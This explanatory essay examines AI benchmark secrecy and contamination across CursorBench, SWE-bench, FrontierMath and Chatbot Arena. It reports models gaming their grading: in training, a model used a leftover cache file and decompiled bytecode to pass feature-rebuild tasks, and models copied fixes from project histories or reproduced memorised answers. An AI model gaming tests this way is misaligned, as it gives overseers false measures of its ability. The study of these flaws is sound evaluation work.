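But Cursor loses much of this benefit by publishing the leaderboard. In December it showed Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort scoring 48.4% for $1.14 a task, and Grok 4.7 at extra high effort scoring 48.6% for $10.19. Haiku used almost four times as many tokens, so it may be slower, but a competitor can see an apparent ninefold saving without running any tests. Cursor keeps only its head start between obtaining a result and publishing it, plus any results it never publishes. Each choice of model also goes out of date quickly. The November leaderboard listed Anthropic's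 Fable 5.1, and three weeks later Fable 5.2 had replaced it.

### Tests as training environments

A CursorBench task consists of a codebase in an isolated container, a request and a grader, the same parts that reinforcement learning needs. Cursor also runs the benchmark on its training infrastructure, so its engineers could turn a test task into a training environment with little work.

A task used for training is no longer a clean test, so a company with 1,000 good tasks has to decide how many to use for training and how many to keep for testing. Being good at making tasks helps with both.

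Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. One way to create these tasks is to give an agent a working codebase with many tests and have it delete a feature while keeping the rest functional. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and it succeeds if the tests for that feature pass.

Even this simple design had loopholes. In one case the model used a leftover cache file to work out the deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another it decompiled Java bytecode, a program's machine-readable form, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these tricks with monitoring tools. A rival that copied the tasks without the repairs would train its model to cheat in the same ways.

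Specialist companies build such environments and sell them to AI developers. A published task would lose most of its price, because developers could download it instead of buying it. A task sold to several developers also gives each of them less of an advantage. A developer that wants an edge therefore has to pay for exclusivity or build its own environments.

A particular set of tasks becomes less of an advantage over time, even if nobody leaks it. In its account of Grok 4.5, Cursor writes that as models improve, they stop learning anything new from existing tasks. Its engineers now specify a problem and a way to verify the solution, and large groups of AI agents build and test the environment. Cursor claims that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. If so, building environments is also becoming easier for any rival with capable agents, and a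 stock of old ones is losing value, though the advantage of knowing which problems to specify may last longer.

Publishing CursorBench might even help Cursor a little. If Anthropic trained Claude on it, Claude might get better at the work Cursor's customers want done, which would improve Cursor's product. But Cursor could no longer use those tasks to measure the improvement, and Claude would improve in competing products too.

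### Plans, weaknesses and the cost of copying

Test cases can reveal what a company intends to build. Cursor does not seem very worried about this. Its changelog names each new category of problem, and Jain announced in March that the company was planning tests for agents that work for long periods on their own computers. A competitor could guess the product's direction from these posts, but such plans stop being secret when the product launches anyway.

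Individual tasks expose more. Cursor shortened and disguised the retry-loop example before publishing it, presumably because the original contained production code and logs. If Cursor published the complete set with results, competitors could see where its agent fails, and their sales teams could demonstrate those failures to customers. A failure would stop being useful to competitors once Cursor fixed it, and if no current model can solve a task, a competitor's own product would probably fail on it too.

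Copying also saves money. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to check each task, its solution and its grader. A rival that downloaded a set of 200 would save 400 hours, or ten working weeks. But it would still have to adapt the tasks to its own product and pay to run them. The most expensive entry on the December leaderboard, Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, cost $48.11 a task, so running all 200 once would cost about $9,600. The rival would also save the checking time only once, because a test needs continual work to stay current.

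### A private set and a cleaned set

A company can keep its working test private and write a second one to share. The private test contains real requests, real code and recent failures, and engineers use it every day. The shared test contains new tasks of the same kinds, graded in the same style, with anything confidential replaced. Cursor could rebuild its retry-loop bug in an invented program. The support company from the earlier examples could rewrite its refund conversations with fictional customers and a fictional shop policy.

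It is hard to clean a task without changing its character, because whoever cleans it tends to tidy it as well, for example by removing the irrelevant log warnings that made the bug hard to find. The company should therefore run a range of models on both sets and publish how closely the scores agree, as *GIM* did for its public and private halves. If the two sets rank models differently, buyers should not treat the shared set as a guide to the private one.

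An owner could also choose tasks that suit its own model. Letting an outside organisation select the tasks to be cleaned would make this harder. Cursor's current samples show what the test is like, but they do not solve the problem because one or two tasks are too few to support a ranking.

The shared set will eventually leak into training data and need replacing. This matters less than a leak of the private set would, because the company does not depend on the shared set for daily decisions. The main drawback of the shared set is that it takes engineers' time, which a small company may reasonably prefer to spend on the product.

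### Whether the advantage comes from the test

The argument that private tests give a lasting advantage depends on a feedback loop. More users produce more sessions, which make better tests, and better tests help engineers improve the product and attract more users. OpenAI argues similarly in its primer for businesses that data collected this way is hard to copy. The argument is reasonable, but it is mostly about the data rather than the secrecy of the tests, since the loop would continue even if Cursor published last year's tasks.

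The data can also be used to train models directly, without a benchmark. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, which record how developers and agents work with code. If Grok 4.5 is better at programming, CursorBench may have contributed little to the improvement.

Cursor's own results suggest that a private test does not protect a lead for long. In March 2026 the company reported that Composer 2 offered the best combination of accuracy and cost on CursorBench. By early November, eleven entries on the leaderboard were both cheaper and more accurate than Composer 2.5. One of them, Haiku 5.5 at low effort, scored 30.9% at 8 cents a task, while Composer 2.5 scored 27.7% at 68 cents. The comparison is a little unfair, since the test had become harder and Composer 2.5 was no longer new. Still, developers without access to the full task set had overtaken Cursor on its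 own test.

A company must also act on its test results. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. A team with a mediocre test and the authority to delay a release may do better than one with an excellent test that managers ignore.

Some outside evidence suggests that Cursor makes competitive models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI products. On its index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when all three ran in Cursor's command-line tool. The fast version of Composer cost $0.44 a task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort in Claude Code. However, these results cannot show how much CursorBench contributed to the model.

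Much of the praise for private tests as a business asset comes from companies that sell evaluation tools and from their investors. The sources in this case also have interests: Jain writes for Cursor, and Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, which mentions CursorBench, promotes a Claude model through a customer's story. Cursor and Anthropic may still be right, and they know more about these tests than anyone else. But there appears to be no independent study showing that a private test gives a company a lasting commercial advantage, or separating the test's effect from that of data, engineers and computing power.

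Such a study would need two similar teams with the same data and models, and only one team could have the private test. Few companies would agree to that. Cursor could provide weaker evidence from its own records by listing the times CursorBench and the public benchmarks favoured different models, and reporting which model did better in live use.

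## A public test that lost its value: SWE-bench

Cursor can keep CursorBench private because the tasks come from its own engineers' work. SWE-bench, for years the standard test of AI programming, takes its tasks from public software projects, and anyone can download them with the answers. In 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the most popular version, because some of the marking was wrong and models had learned some of the answers in training.

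### How the test works

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers also report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Pull requests often include unit tests, short programs that check whether part of the software behaves correctly.

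Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this record into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

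In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the login code searches the database even when nobody has entered a username. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests of existing features still pass. The model does not see these tests during the attempt, but they are on the internet, along with the original two-line fix.

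This design made grading cheap and repeatable. Anyone with a computer can run SWE-bench's unit tests, whereas CursorBench needs AI agents to judge its answers.

### What publication made possible

The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or 4.8% when the researchers told it which files the original programmer had changed. By August 2024, the best systems solved 20%.

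Some of that progress came from people who built better harnesses around existing models. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports these figures and explains that the company used SWE-bench to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous. Outsiders did some of the elicitation needed for that judgement when they raised GPT-4's score tenfold.

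Publication also let outsiders run the test. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in the later Verified version. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, the group blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix. The benchmark's team reran the test on the current models in early 2026, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed results that the AI companies had not reported themselves.

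People could also read the tasks and find mistakes. OpenAI noticed that some seemed impossible and worked with the benchmark's creators to screen 1,699 tasks. It hired 93 programmers, had three review each task, and dropped a task if any reviewer raised a serious objection. One rejected task required solutions to print a warning in the exact words the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see.

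The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected 500 of the remaining tasks, called them SWE-bench Verified and published the reviewers' notes on every screened task. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new benchmark, up from 16% of the original. Some of the increase may have come from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones.

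### The audit of February 2026

Verified became the version that companies quoted when they launched a model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the test.

OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

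The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, a task from the code-checking tool Pylint has a test that requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One pull request had fixed three bugs, but the task based on it described only one and tested all three.

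59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of Verified. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the share was between 5% and 10%, partly because three people had reviewed every task. Those reviewers had a harder job than the auditors because the best models still failed most tasks, so a failure was little evidence that a task was flawed. By the time of the audit, a strong model's repeated failure on a problem was a reason to check the problem for flaws.

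If a model could never pass the 82 flawed problems without cheating, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. This is not a strict limit, because OpenAI described the problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might guess the name `get_annotation` from the style of the surrounding code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, although OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers.

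The audit also does not give the total number of faulty problems. OpenAI did not review the other 362, and examining problems a model fails is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong answers.

Companies have since reported scores well above 83.6%. Morph, a firm that sells access to coding models, lists 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a figure Anthropic itself reported. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model failed about 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI called flawed. The score is compatible with the model having remembered the answers, with it having guessed well, and with OpenAI having been too quick to call some problems flawed.

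### How much memorised answers add

In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing how models did on tasks from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, which the researchers took as evidence that models were unlikely to cheat by reproducing newer code. This was reasonable at the time, but the models they tested solved fewer than one task in twenty.

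OpenAI first suspected contamination when it read GPT-5.2's reasoning on a Django problem. The tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not specify. The model recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 and decided to include it.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in Verified, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. The models were a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, another model checked the cases of strong contamination to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

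All three models could reproduce some of the answers. Given part of the description of the login problem, GPT-5.2 produced the original fix. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a task's description and solution from its identification number alone. OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, so its examples prove that contamination happened but don't show how much it raised the models' scores.

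A simple formula helps to show what is missing. Suppose a model would solve a share *a* of the problems by its own ability. It saw a share *c* of them in training, and has a chance *m* of remembering a problem it saw well enough to pass. Memory only raises the score on problems that the model would otherwise fail, which are a share 1 − *a* of the total, so

observed score = a + c·m·(1 − a)

Suppose a model could solve 60% of the problems without having seen them, but it has seen 30% of them and remembers half of those. Its score would be 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.66. The extra six points equal the rise in the best score on Verified over the six months before the audit.

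Contamination can also change the ranking. A model that solves 64% of the problems without having seen any of them would rank below this one. If every model has seen the same problems, the order stays the same but the gaps shrink, because weaker models have more failures that memorization can turn into passes. With the same *c* and *m*, a model with a true ability of 30% would score 40.5%.

Anyone who knew the product *c·m* could calculate the true ability from the score. A score of 80.9% implies an ability of about 80% if *c·m* is 0.05, and about 73% if it is 0.30. Without a measurement of *c·m*, readers cannot tell which estimate is right.

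The formula assumes that the problems a model has seen are no easier or harder for it than the rest. It also suggests why contamination and bad tests are worse together. On a problem such as the Pylint one, an honest solution almost never passes, however skilled the programmer, so *a* is close to zero and the model gains the full 15 points from remembering the original fix.

### The replacement

In the same audit OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks in three parts:

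| Part | Tasks | Source | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | Private code from 18 start-ups | Scores only |

Scale hoped AI companies would leave the projects it used out of their training data, so it chose open-source ones with licences such as the GPL, which place conditions on reusing the code. OpenAI still found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

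Scale also tried to prevent the `get_annotation` problem by having people write out the requirements and name the functions that the tests expected. Under one set of limits, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them.

Five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. It had run an automated check on the 731 public tasks, which flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

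Some of the broken tasks had the same faults as those in Verified. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises scores instead of lowering them. The engineers picked weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the public set, but the agents did so in only 4.1%, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

OpenAI also reported that scores on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The real increase is smaller, because the 23.3% was GPT-5's score at medium effort, with a limit of $2 and 50 turns per task. In the main results of the same paper, GPT-5 scored 41.8% at high effort. The harness also affects scores. The best score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* is 61.5%, though that leaderboard lacks several of the newest models.

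Models could also cheat on Pro without relying on training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Epoch prevents this on Verified by deleting the later history before running the test.

### A competitor as auditor

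OpenAI's models compete on both tests, and the company had reason to dislike the results. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI's criticism of Pro, dated 8 July 2026, came as it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Morph's list of developers' self-reported scores gives that model 64.6% on Pro, compared with 80.0% for Claude Fable 5.

The way OpenAI chose problems for the February audit could also have favoured its own models. It looked for faults in problems that o3 had failed, but not in problems that o3 had solved and a rival's model had failed.

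But OpenAI had helped to make Verified, had recommended Pro, and used its own model as the first example of contamination. More importantly, readers do not have to trust OpenAI, because anyone can open the Pylint task and see that the test requires a function name the issue never mentions. Outsiders have found similar faults in Pro. Morph describes one report to Scale about a task whose instructions call for an empty value but whose test expects "1".

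### Repairing and replacing public tests

The best argument for keeping tests public is that more people can find their flaws. If SWE-bench had been secret, models would have had less chance to memorise the answers, but its badly written tests would have had the same flaws and far fewer people could have noticed them. Secrecy does not ensure good questions, and errors were later found in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that is mostly hidden.

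Outsiders cannot check the private parts of SWE-bench Pro for faults. Scale used much the same process to build all three parts, so the 276 commercial tasks probably have many of the same faults as the public ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the commercial ones. Scale regards such drops as a sign of how well models handle unfamiliar code, but they might equally mean that the start-ups' code is harder to work with or that more of those tasks are broken. The held-out tasks would give a fairer comparison because they resemble the public ones, but Scale does not plan to put those results on its public leaderboards.

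A public test can be repaired once people have found its faults. According to Morph, Scale released a checked version of the public set with 642 tasks in September 2026. If these all come from the original 731, Scale dropped only 89, far fewer than OpenAI had called broken. Scale must then have repaired many of the tasks OpenAI flagged, or disagreed that they were broken.

Repairing the tests does not help if models have already learned the answers, though. That problem requires writing or collecting new tasks. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that their method could supply new issues indefinitely and that researchers could test each model on issues more recent than its training data. Verified nevertheless kept the same 500 problems. Collecting issues can be automated, but checking them takes a lot of work, and OpenAI's first screening had required more than 5,000 individual reviews.

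*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes two newer approaches. SWE-rebench automatically and continuously collects fresh tasks from GitHub. DeepSWE has 113 newly written tasks whose solutions never appeared in the public projects' histories, but a developer could still train on a copy of the benchmark. The small number of tasks also makes its scores less precise. At a score of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, compared with about 4 for a test of 500 tasks.

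Wohnig and colleagues recommend replacing a fixed share of the questions in every round. If a benchmark replaced a fifth of its tasks every three months, none would stay in use for more than 15 months. If this reduced the share of tasks seen by the model in the earlier example from 30% to 5%, its score would fall from 66% to 61%, one point above its true ability. The organisers would have to adjust for differences in difficulty between rounds, or an easier round would look like progress.

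Replacing benchmarks often may be getting more practical. OpenAI says AI agents now make it much easier to find faults in a benchmark. In its audit of Pro, the agents were less likely than the engineers to call a task broken, and they missed many of the weak tests that the engineers noticed. A benchmark checked only by agents would therefore probably still accept some incomplete fixes.

SWE-bench Multimodal, a later version from the same team in which the issues include images, keeps the evaluation of its test set private. Developers submit their models' answers to be scored. This makes it harder to train on the tests, but a developer whose model's correct answer fails because of a function's name may be unable to find out why.

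## Unequal access to hidden tests: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

A hidden test gives a fair comparison only if every developer knows equally little about it. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and held most of the problems and their solutions. The problems had been unpublished from the start, and many people had assumed that no AI company could see them.

### Who could see FrontierMath

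Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the test, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. A program checks each answer. The answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. None of the six models Epoch tried solved more than 2% of the problems.

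Few of FrontierMath's contributors knew that OpenAI was funding it. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch had them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems or write them in online editors such as Overleaf.

On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of 25% on FrontierMath. A new version of the FrontierMath paper appeared the same day with thanks to OpenAI for its support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. Epoch explained what OpenAI had received in return only after the LessWrong post prompted it to a month later. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, wrote in reply to the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

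Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying, but Epoch admitted that it had not done so consistently.

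The set of 50 was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu's reply on LessWrong gave the impression that Epoch already had the set, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that his team was still developing it and could not vouch for the 25% score until they had run their own test. Glazer personally believed the score. Epoch's own results later differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers several innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems.

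Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. It has since disclosed that xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, and said that it publishes such results regardless of the outcome. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, Epoch offers any developer, for a fee, the programs that check solutions to a newer collection of unsolved problems, and commits to giving no one exclusive access. But OpenAI kept its exclusive access to the original problems, now called Tiers 1–3, and later commissioned a harder set, Tier 4.

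### Whether access helped OpenAI

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor answered that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody outside could check it.

Other commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. Because OpenAI had the answers, it could run FrontierMath on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score. A rival had to wait for Epoch to test its finished model and got only one score. OpenAI staff have denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

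When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely. This allows a partial check of whether OpenAI's models learned from the solutions. If they did, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company had.

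| Model and set | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher on the 20 withheld Tier 4 problems than on the others, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* interprets the figures as "no evidence of over-fitting". However, the withheld problems may be easier, which could mask a small benefit from access to the others.

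Epoch chose the withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3 at random, so that comparison is fairer. It shows scores 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, a gap that Epoch says is not statistically significant. But with only 53 withheld solutions, the gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the comparison would reliably detect only an advantage of about 21 points or more. The results make wholesale memorisation unlikely but do not rule out a moderate benefit. They also cannot show whether OpenAI used the test to choose better training methods, which was the LessWrong commenters' main worry, because doing so would probably have improved its models' scores on the withheld problems too.

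Secrecy did help keep the problems out of ordinary training data, and it left companies other than OpenAI without an answer key to train on. But material that helps solve a secret problem may already be public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint.

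### Errors in 42% of the problems

At the launch, Epoch had a second group of experts review a random sample of problems, and about 1 in 20 needed correction. In October 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. On 11 May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After human experts checked them, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the second version corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these are 42% of the original 350.

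Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". It does not break them down by type or say which AI systems found them. Models ranked in much the same order on the new version, but all of them scored higher.

So for a year and a half FrontierMath had made models look worse at mathematics than they were. This affected the conclusions of Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which pooled more than 100 runs of various models on Tiers 1–3 and found that 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run. Epoch estimated that unlimited further runs would not raise this figure above 70%. Of the other 30%, it allowed 10 percentage points for faulty problems, which it thought cautious, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond current models. The later review changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems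 in those tiers. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach must have been faulty, and models may have answered some of them correctly and been marked wrong.

Underestimating AI is a problem if people use FrontierMath as a warning. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that some contributors probably hoped it would be one. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3.

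It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to secrecy. Unlike with SWE-bench, almost nobody outside Epoch, its contributors and OpenAI could compare a problem with its solution. If the answer key was wrong, a rival whose model answered correctly would see only a lower score, while OpenAI could check the key and find the error. Epoch's notices do not mention whether OpenAI reported any errors.

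But publication might have helped less than one would expect. Epoch made ten problems from Tiers 1–3 public in a set dated February 2025, and one of them contained a mistake that Epoch corrected only in January 2026. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, but Epoch's program had marked them wrong. Few people have both the expertise to check such problems and a spare day to do it. AI systems able to check them may not have existed much before 2026, so many of FrontierMath's errors could have lasted until then even if it had been public.

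### An evaluator that sells training data

Epoch's conflict of interest came from its sponsor. Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, has a conflict within its own business because it sells training data to the AI developers whose models it ranks with its private SEAL tests.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that this arrangement can favour Scale's customers even if no question leaks. Suppose Scale hires a group of physicists to write training problems for one developer, then hires the same group to write a hidden test. The test will share the physicists' favourite topics, their phrasing and their idea of a good answer, so the developer will have paid for training material that resembles the test. Scale also has a commercial incentive to favour its customers, because a developer that ranks higher after buying Scale's data is a good advertisement for the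 data.

Scale lists a model on a SEAL leaderboard only if the developer is encountering the questions for the first time. This rule stops companies from collecting the questions during one test and preparing for the next, but it doesn't address the problem of shared authors. The conflict intensified in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

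None of this proves that a SEAL ranking is wrong. Scale could test for the problem by having independent experts write a second set of questions on the same subjects and checking whether its customers' models do worse on them relative to other models. It could also name the developers on each leaderboard that have bought related data. This wouldn't reveal any questions, although customers might object.

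### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, needs no secret questions because its users make them up. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. The Arena, now a company, converts the votes into ratings with a formula similar to the one used in chess:

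probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Equal ratings mean each model has an even chance of winning a vote, and a 100-point lead means A should win 64% of the votes. The Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes.

A rating is estimated from a sample of votes, so it has a margin of error. Between two evenly matched models, one rating point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of win rate. After 1,000 votes, the win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The rating's error is slightly larger in practice because the opponents' ratings are also uncertain.

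Singh and colleagues (2025) showed this with a real model in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model from the company Cohere, and the copies received ratings 17 points apart. Several of the authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

### The best of 27

The paper mainly criticized private testing, in which the Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see how they did and decide which to release. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Smaller developers had tested far fewer, and many did not know they could test privately.

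Suppose a developer enters several versions that are all equally good. Each gets a rating somewhat above or below its true level by chance, and the developer picks the highest. If the errors follow a normal curve, the winner's rating is too high by these amounts on average:

| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points, at 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
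| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 |

A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, so no user would notice it in conversation. It can still move a model up several places on the leaderboard when the leading models are close together. Testing ten versions gives about three-quarters of the excess that testing 27 does.

In practice the versions differ in quality, so choosing the best is partly good engineering. Suppose their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the error. The highest-scoring of 27 versions will then score about 31 points above the average version, and half of that lead will be luck.

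Even the real half is somewhat suspect, because it measures how much Arena voters like a model. Meta advertised a rating of 1417, then the second highest, for an "experimental" chat version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and it entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because the test used prompts similar to the training data, the result provides little evidence about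 whether the model improved elsewhere.

### The Arena's reply

The Arena disputed many of the paper's figures and said that any developer was free to submit more models. It argued that its policy already prevented developers from reporting only their highest test score, because it published ratings only for models that they later released. It also objected that the paper's simulations of the selection effect treated models of different quality as equally good.

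The last objection is partly right, since the example with real differences shows that the best score is not all luck. But the publication rule offers limited protection, because a developer can release the version with the luckiest rating. New votes remove the luck. If the Arena kept the 1,000 votes from private testing and added 9,000 after release, an excess of 22 points would shrink to about two. If it discarded the private votes, the excess would disappear at once. By then, however, the developer would already have quoted the early figure in its launch announcements.

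Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to stop developers from withdrawing scores and to limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three. The Arena replied that it made no sense to publish scores for models that nobody else could use, but it agreed to improve how it chooses which models to show voters. After the Llama 4 episode, it had already said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It had also released more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection and tightened its rules to make evaluations reproducible.

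As a compromise, the Arena could state how many private versions a developer tested before each release, without giving their scores. Neither side's main proposal requires this. Readers who saw that a developer had tested 27 versions could then decide for themselves how much to discount the new model's rating.

The same information is missing from many other claims about AI. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom complain that companies announce the open mathematical problems their models solve but not the ones they fail, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark fixes 68 unsolved problems in advance, gives every model the same budget of $300 per problem and reports all the results. Of the five systems they tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none. Because no one had solved the problems before, there was no answer key for a sponsor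 to own, and none was needed because a program checks the proofs.

### How scores leak a hidden test

Selection also degrades tests whose questions stay secret, because every reported score reveals information about the answers. In the simplest case, a developer submits answers to a yes/no test, changes one answer and submits again. The change in score shows which answer is right. With 200 questions and exact scores, about 200 submissions reveal the whole key.

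Random guessing works surprisingly well too. On a yes/no test with 1,000 questions, a developer that knows nothing about the subject could submit 100 random answer sheets. It would keep the sheets that score above 50%, reverse every answer on those that score below 50%, and take a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet should score about 60%, although the developer has learned only a little about this particular test and nothing about the subject.

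Few developers would do this deliberately. More often, a team tries many versions of its model on a hidden test and keeps the best. Suppose a team tests 27 equally good versions on the 200 support conversations from the earlier example, and any two versions get different results on 10% of the conversations. The best-scoring version will look about three percentage points better than it is. This inflation is smaller than in Chatbot Arena because all the versions face the same questions and tend to get the same results on them.

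The obvious remedy is to limit submissions, as Scale does with its first-encounter rule. Another is to report only clear improvements. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a leaderboard that shows a developer's best score so far and updates it only when a new submission beats it by more than a set margin. With a margin of five points, the displayed score can rise at most 20 times between 0 and 100%, however many versions the developer submits, so most submissions reveal very little. Almost all the random answer sheets would get the same displayed score. However, a team with a real three-point gain would see no change and might abandon a good idea.

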